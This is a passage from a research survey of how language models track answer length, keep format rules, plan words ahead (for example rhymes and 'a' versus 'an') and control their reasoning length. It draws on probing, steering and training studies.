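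Other researchers tried to fix the problem through training. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues added length limits to two standard sets of chatbot prompts, found that models often broke the limits, and trained models to comply. The same year, Butcher and colleagues applied Takase and Okazaki's countdown encoding to large language models. According to *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Butcher and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to finish its text coherently near the desired length.

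*Length Value Model* (April 2026) leaves the writing model unchanged and adds a second network that estimates the remaining length at every step. Software uses these estimates to favour tokens that lead to an answer of the right length. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact targets from 30.9 to 64.8 on a version of LIFEBench that counts tokens.

Simply showing a model good examples can backfire. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, compared training methods in March 2026, using requests for 10 to 4,000 words. Qwen2.5-7B began with a LIFEBench score of 53.84 on targets under 4,000 words. Training it to imitate answers of the right length lowered the score to 30.05. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each, raised it to 70.94. The reward was:

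reward = 1 − |words written − words requested| ÷ words requested, with a minimum of 0

One likely reason for the difference is that imitation only shows the model successes, while reinforcement learning also penalises its misses.

The LARFT method adds counting practice to this. After the model writes an answer, LARFT shows it that answer with the question "Count how many words are in the text above?" and trains it on the correct number. With both kinds of training at once, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.57.

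Zhang, Du and colleagues also tried the counting practice alone, which tests whether better tracking is enough to improve control. It made almost no difference, with Qwen2.5-3B going from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. When they followed it with reinforcement learning, the four models they tested scored an average of 3.93 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Counting practice seems to help only when the model is also rewarded for using what it learned.

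They then trained probes to predict the length of the finished answer from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. At the last token, when that length is the length so far, the probes did well from the second layer onwards, as expected, since a transformer receives information about each token's position. At the first token of the answer, the probes failed in the early layers, began to work at around layer 10, and worked best on the model with LARFT training. Zhang, Du and colleagues interpret this as a plan for the length of the answer. The probes could instead be detecting the number in the request. A model trained to match its answer's length to that number would then give better probe results even if it planned no further ahead than before.

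## From 2023: format rules, and whether a model registers that it is keeping them

A word count is one of many rules that a short program can check. In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Google released IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that use 25 kinds of such rules. The rules include writing entirely in lower case, using no commas, giving a fixed number of bullets, and putting the whole answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Heo and colleagues (2024) note in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* that GPT-4 scored about 80%. They asked whether a model's hidden states show that it is going to keep a rule.

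### What a model has to know to keep a rule

Format rules differ in what a model needs to know each time it picks a token:

| Rule | What the model needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| All lower case; no commas | The rule |
| Exactly three bullets; a keyword at least three times | The rule and a running count |
| Valid JSON; the whole answer in quotation marks; a set closing sentence | The rule and what it still has to close or add |

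The first kind of rule needs no tracking. A model can keep to lower case by giving a low score to every token that contains a capital letter, at every step, whatever it has written so far. An answer entirely in lower case is therefore not evidence that the model monitors its output.

Bullets raise the same problem as word counts, on a smaller scale. JSON is different again. Suppose a model has written this much:

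`{"answer": "Paris", "places": ["France"`

When a model writing JSON has a list open inside a larger object, it has to close them with `]` and then `}`. If it leaves one out or swaps them, the whole answer is invalid. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues found LSTM cells that tracked this sort of open structure in quotation marks and indentation.

### Fifty-eight new rules

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 rules rather than the general skill of following rules. Developers often train models on artificial examples of rule-following, and at least one company built its examples from IFEval's list. So in July 2025 Pyatkin's team released IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new rules, such as writing two statements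 for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. The scores alone don't establish that, because the researchers also chose the new rules to be challenging. Keeping a two-to-one ratio, for example, requires two running counts. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on the same rules as the test but with different numbers. For "at most N sentences", for example, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the test's own range. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the test's, did about as well as the second and often better. This suggests that a model can learn a counting rule in a way that depends partly on the numbers used in training.

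A rule that a program can check is also convenient for reinforcement learning, because the program can hand out the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the TÜLU 3 model this way, on IFEval's rules plus 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. The gains varied by type of rule:

| Rules | Before training | After training |
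| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval: upper and lower case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval: format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Counting improved by far the least of the IFBench rules. When Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of rules out of the training, the IFEval score barely changed without the case or format rules and fell most without the length or keyword rules. That would make sense if models need almost no training to follow constant rules but need practice to count. However, the model was already so good at case and format that it had little room to improve.

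The training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained like this tend to prioritize the rule over the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, most models write a decent recipe and break the rule, whereas the trained ones tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, places Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. These models follow the 58 rules much better than the models of mid-2025 did. It is harder to tell whether they would follow new rules equally well, because the 58 rules and the code that checks them have been public since 2025, and developers can optimise their models for them, as they did with IFEval.

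### Breaking a rule while thinking about it

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may want that text to follow rules too. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 mathematics and science questions, each paired with one of six rules. In one version, the rule applied to the reasoning text. In the other, it applied to the answer, which also had to include the model's reasoning. The models followed the rule in 57.3% of answers but in only 15.6% of reasoning texts.

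No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or all capitals, though GPT-OSS-120B produced valid JSON in 75% of its answers. The result for capitals is more informative because that rule requires no tracking, so losing count can't explain the zero score. Kwon and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which rewards reasoning models for correct final answers and puts little weight on how the reasoning text looks. This fits what happened when they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on just 238 examples of reasoning that followed the rules. Its score rose from 0% to 35% on capitals, though only from 0% to 9% on JSON.

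In one of their examples, they told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. Its reasoning text began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." The model restated the rule correctly, but broke it by doing so. A later study, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), guards against this by telling models not to mention the rule, which matters most when the rule is to avoid a particular word.

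When Kwon and colleagues told models that their reasoning had broken the instructions and let them try again, compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of that gain came from models meeting the word limit more often, because they tended to reason more briefly the second time.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning first can make them worse at keeping rules in their final answers, and that their attention to the rules was lower when they reasoned. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, found that the effect depends on the rule. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with and without reasoning. Overall scores fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points with reasoning on, while 10% to 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Scores rose by 5.3 points on rules that call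 for counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and fell by 8.5 on rules about exact local form, which one stray character can break.

Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into the two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models is unsurprising. But the same split appeared in four Hunyuan models, which gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on the first group and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on the second. Longer answers explain much of the loss, since they offer more chances for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

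Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to score how closely each reasoning text matched the rule. The scores had almost no correlation with success, at about 0.02 for the counting and coordination rules and −0.05 for the exact-form rules. A clearer positive correlation would be expected if models checked rules in their reasoning text. On counting and coordination, the reasoning was most relevant to the rule when the model failed with reasoning but passed without it. A search-relevance score is a crude measure, and a model may discuss a rule at length because it is struggling with it. Still, finding a rule mentioned in the reasoning text gives little reason to expect the answer to obey it.

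### Adding a rule from the inside

A format rule also changes the model's hidden states. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran a model on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without the instruction "ensuring the output is valid JSON". For each request, they took the difference between the two hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Averaging these differences over many requests cancels out the topics and leaves a direction for JSON.

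They then gave the model new requests with no rule in them and added this direction to the hidden states at one layer, at every token. For format rules, the software worked out the amount to add:

amount = average reading on prompts with the rule − current reading

A reading is how far a hidden state extends along the direction. If the average reading for prompts with the JSON rule is 12 and the current state's reading is 5, the software moves the state 7 further along the direction.

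When the prompt did not state the format rule, the four models met it about 10% of the time without steering, by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no comma. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt stated the rule, the models complied in 60% to 90% of cases, and steering raised compliance further in two of the four. For one of the small Gemma models, a direction taken from the assistant version steered the base version better than the base version's own direction.

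Stolfo and colleagues derived a steering direction from requests to be brief. The more of it they added, the shorter the answers became. One prompt for a film plot produced 324 words with no steering, 81 at a strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. The direction also helped models stay within limits of one to five sentences, but any push towards brevity would do that, so the result doesn't suggest that the models were counting.

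The direction for "don't use this word" raised the forbidden word's score, so adding it would have made the word more likely. Stolfo and colleagues had to make a direction for including the word and subtract that instead. The original direction therefore seems to represent what the instruction is about, rather than whether the output complies.

Steering also did badly on rules that require a particular closing sentence. Stolfo and colleagues reasonably suggested that the averaging blurred the required sentence because it differed from prompt to prompt. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a test of steering methods, happens to avoid that problem because one of its five rules always requires the same closing sentence, "Hope this helps!" The best methods could push models towards lower case fairly well, but every method scored 0% on the closing sentence in all three models,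 which blurring can't explain.

Timing seems a better explanation. This kind of steering pushes equally at every token, which suits a rule that applies throughout the text. A closing sentence belongs only at the end, so the model would also need to detect that it had reached the end. Cai and colleagues' results don't prove this, since a single direction might also be too imprecise to produce an exact string of words. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) addresses a related weakness, that constant steering can damage the text, by adjusting the steering strength at each step.

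Cai and colleagues also show that these directions capture little of rule-following. Averaged over the five rules, stating the rule in the prompt worked 89.9% to 95.6% of the time, depending on the model, while the best steering method for each model worked 28.0% to 39.3% of the time. Their marking was stricter than Stolfo and colleagues', since an answer also had to be coherent and address the question. Even so, a model given the instruction "answer in lower case" must be doing much more than shifting its hidden states in one direction.

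### Forecasting a broken rule

Stolfo and colleagues compared prompts with and without a rule. Two other studies included the rule in every prompt and compared cases where the model went on to follow it with cases where it didn't.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions in exactly three numbered bullets, or in JSON with specified fields. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would have the right format. The probe declined to predict when its confidence was below a threshold. Using separate examples, they chose the lowest threshold that made at least 90% of the remaining predictions correct.

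Bullet formatting was easier to predict than JSON formatting. On two of the three sets of questions, the JSON probe reached the confidence threshold in only a small share of cases, as low as 8%, and at least 84% of those predictions were correct. On the third set, it never reached the threshold and so made no predictions. The 84% should be compared with how often the model broke the format. If it did so four times in five, a probe that always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time.

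Most of Ashok and May's experiments concerned other behaviour, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Across their experiments, probes did better on larger models and somewhat worse when the output was long. Probes trained on some multiple-choice and sentiment datasets also worked on others. They did not test whether a probe trained on bullets could predict failures on JSON.

Heo and colleagues did run that kind of test. They trained linear probes on models' hidden states to separate successes from failures on IFEval-style rules. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar rules, but did little better than guessing on kinds of rules they hadn't seen in training. Pushing the hidden states along the success direction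 made models keep slightly more rules, and similar pushes in random directions did not help as much.

### A self-check, or just a harder prompt?

The successful probes read hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has produced any output to check, so they don't show that a model knows whether it is following instructions. Those hidden states are the same whatever answer follows. If a model answers one prompt ten times, with some randomness, and breaks the rule in four of the answers, the probe makes the same prediction for all ten. At most, it can detect how likely the prompt is to lead to a failure.

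The probe may only detect hard prompts. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) treats a model's competence at a task as a confounder in any study of how it represents instructions, and checks for it by scoring whether an answer is correct separately from whether it is at least the right kind of answer. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025) raises a similar problem for tests of how well models estimate their own chances of complying, because the usual benchmarks mix several factors.

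Two results suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Ashok and May used probes on the same kind of hidden state to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the probes performed close to chance. If they were picking up a general signal of difficulty, they should have done better. Heo and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and of the rule, and separately reworded prompts without changing their meaning. The success direction was more closely related to the wording than to either kind of difficulty.

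That suggests a third possibility, that the direction reflects how firmly the model registers the rule as it reads the prompt. This would explain why pushing along the direction helps a little, which would be strange if the direction only recorded difficulty. In the word-count experiments of Zhan and colleagues, rephrasing the same request more than halved Claude Opus 4.8's score, which looks like the same phenomenon seen in the model's output. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models sometimes overlook a simple rule even when nothing conflicts with it. Adding sentences to the prompt that link or reconcile the rules cut violations by 39%.

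Senthil Kumar's last experiment is also consistent with this. It used prompts on which a model passed in one mode and failed in the other, and replaced hidden states from when the model read the prompt. Averaged over layers, this restored success in 32% to 58% of the exact-form cases, depending on model size, and in 14% to 40% of the counting and coordination cases. Whether a model keeps an exact-form rule seems to depend more on its state before it starts writing, whereas a count presumably requires more computation during writing.

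None of this is monitoring in the sense of checking the output. A model that did check its output should carry a clearer signal partway through the answer, once it has written some text that keeps or breaks the rule. Heo and colleagues also probed there, and the results were close to chance. This isn't conclusive, because the middle of an answer can contain almost anything, which makes a shared direction harder to find, and a rule about the closing sentence doesn't apply yet.

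A better test would take many answers to one prompt that forbids commas, some with a comma and some without, and compare the hidden states a few words after the comma. The prompt's difficulty couldn't explain a difference, because every answer would share the same prompt. The probe might still be detecting the comma and not the violation, so researchers would also need to run the same texts under a prompt that allows commas. If the signal appeared only when the rule was in force, the model would be registering its own mistake. The researchers could then alter the signal to see whether the model became less likely to write another comma.

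## From 2023: evidence that models prepare for words they have not yet written

After the words "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model will probably write "New", then "York", then "City". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, took the hidden state at "in" from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to predict "York" from it. On a sample of ordinary text, their best method correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time.

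A model that keeps to a length or an outline has to prepare for text well beyond the next token. The GPT-J result shows that a single hidden state holds some information about such text. It does not show how far ahead that information reaches, whether the model stored it for later use, or whether it affects the words in between.

### Reading "York" before "New"

Pal and colleagues got their best result by running GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, replacing one of its hidden states with the one from "in" in the Madison Square Garden prompt, and letting the model continue. If it then wrote "New York City", the information had to come from the inserted state, because the new prompt didn't mention Madison Square Garden. Ordinary prompts, such as a request to say more about something, drew out relatively little, so the researchers trained an artificial prompt, made of ten learned lists of numbers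 instead of words, to draw out as much as possible.

The transplanted run received "New" before it had to produce "York", and "York" is a good guess after "New" even without the transplanted hidden state. A simple table of common token pairs was right in 20.1% of cases. The hidden state probably accounts for much of the difference between the table's accuracy and the transplanted run's, though some of it may arise because GPT-J is far better than a table at continuing fragments.

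The method worked best where the text was predictable. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, the method found the token after that 26% of the time, compared with 95% when the probability was above 90%. The overall figure may also overstate the method's accuracy, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They looked no further than three tokens past the next one, so their results don't show whether the model prepares for text much further ahead.

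### By-product or preparation

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a model's computation at one token can help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the present token happens to help later as well. For example, to predict "New", the model has to work out that the answer is New York, and the same computation helps it predict "York". Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at one token that is useless there, because it will help with a later token.

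Training could produce pre-caching even though the model only predicts the next token. Later tokens draw on earlier hidden states through attention. When the model makes an error at token 50, training therefore adjusts both the computation at token 50 and the computations at tokens 1 to 49 that fed into it. This can teach the model to store information before it is needed.

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations by blocking those backward corrections, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but its training never rewards those states for being useful later. Comparing it with an ordinary model gives a measure of pre-caching:

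myopia gap = prediction error of the myopic model − prediction error of the ordinary model

They first tested this on an artificial task that makes pre-caching worthwhile. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it must output x. If the switch is on, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position and store it for later, even though the output at that position doesn't use it.

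The ordinary model learned to do this. Probes found the current sine in its hidden states after the first layer and the total after the second. When the switch was on 10% of the time, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.97 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. It kept storing sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, though about nine in ten of them were never used.

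Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the error by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit. So in a small model, most of the useful information in earlier hidden states seems to be a by-product. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion parameters.

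This test can miss some kinds of planning, because a passage of 64 tokens has no distant conclusion to prepare for. The error is also an average over all tokens, so a model could plan only the few words that require planning, such as rhymes, without changing the average much. How much a model prepares also depends on what it was trained to do. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mainly held information about the next few tokens before they began to write. Models trained to find paths, where the right first step depends on the destination, also held much information about later tokens.

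### What a probe can predict from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the whole response:

| Property | Example of a task |
| --- | --- |
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step |
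| Choice of character | Continue a story by introducing an animal |
| Final choice | Explain first, then pick an option |
| Correctness of the answer | Answer a hard medical question |
| Correctness of a stance | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree |

The study used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The predicted lengths and step counts followed the true ones closely for the chat models and less closely for the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes did clearly better than guessing for both kinds of model.

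*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) later repeated the animal task with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Probes on several of the newer Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

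The prompt alone could explain the results that Dong and colleagues describe as planning, as with the probes that predict broken format rules. A question about why oceans matter will get a longer answer than one about the capital of France, and a probe could predict that difference from the topic. The models also always wrote their most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one response. Every property of that response could therefore in principle be predicted from the prompt, whether or not the model had planned anything.

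Dong and colleagues also tested their probes on prompts from a different source. For example, a probe trained on school maths problems had to predict step counts for another collection of maths problems. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, so the probes weren't just exploiting quirks of one dataset. This doesn't answer the objection, because complicated problems need more steps in both collections. As with format rules, a stronger test would compare many answers to the same prompt and check whether hidden states early in each answer predict its length. Researchers returned to length in 2026 with probes that estimate, at every token, how much of the answer remains.

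Hanna and Ameisen tested more directly whether the hidden states that the probes read determine which animal appears in the story. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced all the hidden states at the first prompt's last token with those from the second. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The model may have been relying on information stored in the rest of the prompt, which was still in place.

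In one of the stories, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage. Hanna and Ameisen point out that "small" and "curious" would suit many animals, so the model could have written them without planning to write "fox".

The models can't report well what the length probes detect. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths. The chat models' estimates were slightly better, but still far worse than the probes'.

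### A carrot and a rabbit

Rhyme makes planning easier to test, because the first line of a couplet restricts a word the model will write much later. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line had to rhyme and make sense, and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

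A model could write most of the line before looking for a rhyme, but then there might be no rhyming word that fits. It could instead choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

To see which of these Claude did, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the model using features. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that is active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for words that could end it, including "rabbit". They then changed these features and let the model write:

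| Change at the line break | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Insert "green" | The line ends in "green" and no longer rhymes |

The "green" result is especially informative because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", so rhyme alone does not explain the model's choice of last word.

Changing "rabbit" to "habit" also changed the words before it. "Like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, and "a powerful" to "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide planning into forward planning, which is forming a representation of a later word in advance, and backward planning, which is using that representation to choose the words in between. A model could plan forward without planning backward if it represented a rhyme early but only used it at the end of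 the line, even where it didn't fit the words before it.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a model chooses between "a" and "an". In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers behind the couplet study gives the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin its answer with "An", the model must already be preparing to write "astronomer".

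Maar and colleagues object that the couplet study rests on a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. Three studies published in 2026 tested couplets in open models, and their results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues found both forward and backward planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little sign of backward planning in Qwen-3 models. Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that only one of their 14 models used rhyme information stored at the line break.

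### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Maar and colleagues steered models with directions computed as differences between average activations, as Stolfo and colleagues did for format rules. One direction came from comparing 85 lines that rhyme with "pain" and 85 that rhyme with "sick". They added the direction at a single token at the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as it normally rhymed with the old one.

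Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. But "pain" already contains the sound that the second line has to match. Making "pain" look like "sick" would therefore also change the rhyme of a model that makes no preparation and only refers back to the first line when it reaches the rhyme. The result meets Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, but doesn't show that the model chose anything in advance.

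The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme found there must have been added by the model. Ma and Rui first showed that linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The signal grew with model size and was specific to couplets. On ordinary text, similar probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting a token eight places ahead, which is about how far away the rhyme was.

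They then tested whether the models used this information. They took a line ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear", and copied the hidden states at one token from the second run into the first. If the model then wrote something like "and hoped that someone would appear", the copied states had changed the rhyme. The table shows how often that happened when they copied the states from every layer:

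| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. A probe could also read the rhyme there in the other models, but changing it made almost no difference. One explanation Ma and Rui offer is that the line break picks up the rhyme by attending to the word before it, and nothing uses it afterwards. The three-unit network of Geiger and colleagues also contained information that a probe could read but the model did not use.

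Ma and Rui copied hidden states in Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time and found that the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, the line break controlled it, with a peak effect of 63% at layer 33. They traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but a second experiment, which used steering, showed the same pattern in the three largest models.

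Maar and colleagues' data are more consistent with this than their conclusion suggests. When they steered at the line break instead of the last word, the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model therefore stands out in two independent studies, and the strong effect in the smaller Gemma2 shows that size alone doesn't determine the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku belongs in the same group as these two Gemma models.

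Hanna and Ameisen report that the larger Qwen-3 models instead begin the second line with little preparation. A few tokens before the end, features that signal "near the end of a line of poetry" become active. These features make the models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sounds they have to match. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Strengthening a related set of end-of-line features made the models end the line early, and suppressing them made the line run on.

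These models therefore track their place in the line and use it to control when they search for a rhyme and when they stop. An October 2025 study examined a similar mechanism in prose, where a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues checked whether the words of a second line predict its rhyme without the first line. One model completed a line about a house of "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", and had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every" again. If the model had chosen these words to lead to the rhyme, it should still produce an "-ick" word more often than chance. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

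Topic could explain part of this. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about stars more likely, and a line about stars may well end in "light" even if rhyme played no part in the model's choice of words. However, the steering direction came from an average over many lines, which should remove most of the influence of topic, and lines written under steering still led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to theirs.

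Hanna and Ameisen reached a different result with five Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words in the middle of the second line changed as well. To test whether these changes helped the model reach the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the old and new versions of the line and had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either version, so the new wording didn't seem to help.

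The two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the wording of the second was the only clue to the rhyme. Even wording that only slightly favoured the rhyme would show up in the results. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could get the rhyme from them whatever the wording of the second line. Wording that favoured the rhyme would then make less difference. Maar and colleagues also count any result above chance as evidence of planning, however small the effect.

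Both results can therefore be true of the same model. A Qwen-3 model may choose words that lean somewhat towards the rhyme, while relying mainly on attending to earlier text when it reaches the end of the line. This is much weaker preparation than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the specific word "rabbit" was active in advance and shaped the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen did find backward planning over shorter distances. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Its hidden states contained features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing those features made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got the article wrong,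 making the features five times stronger corrected many of the errors.

"An accountant" might be a phrase that the model treats as a single unit. To rule this out, Hanna and Ameisen also used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer will be 1. Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Larger models chose the right verb, again using features for the upcoming number.

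Maar and colleagues found that steering could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models, including the smallest. Responding to steering is easier for a model than choosing the correct article without help. The steering direction came from comparing questions that lead to answers like "an eye" with questions that lead to answers like "a heart", so it may have contained the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen checked for a similar shortcut by letting the "accountant" features act only directly on the output. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence normally passes through intermediate features that select the article.

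The largest Qwen-3 models also showed signs of planning short phrases. In a small share of couplets, a feature for the final word was active a few tokens before the model wrote it, as with "night" in the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features as a model continued a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring" before "dream".

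They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan further ahead. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. None of the three studies tests this directly, although Maar and colleagues found that chat models scored higher on their planning measures than base models.

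### Following a plan that is written out

A model can also write its plan down, for example as a numbered list of steps. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning. It makes it easier for the model to keep its place. For maths problems, Dong and colleagues prompted models to begin with "Step 1:", and a model that has just finished the part labelled "Step 4" only needs that label to identify step 5 as next.

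Even with a perfect plan, the model still has to carry out every step correctly. If each step has the same chance of success and the model never repairs a mistake, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

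In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a long list of words, each with a number. At every turn, they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even in models that made no mistakes at the start. This was partly due to the models' own errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models could complete more steps but were still vulnerable to this effect. Letting a model reason before each answer largely removed it.

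The researchers specified the next words at every turn, so the task doesn't test whether a model can track its progress through its own plan. An agent working through its own to-do list also has to work out which steps it has finished, and it can skip a step, repeat one, or mark one as done too early.

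## From January 2025: controlling how long a model reasons

In January 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, a way of making a model reason for more or less time than it otherwise would. In one example, a model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to end its reasoning. Software blocked the attempt and added the word "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and answered three.

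A reasoning model ends its working with a special marker before it answers. The working can be very long. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote an average of 13,008 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Each token takes computing time and makes the user wait longer.

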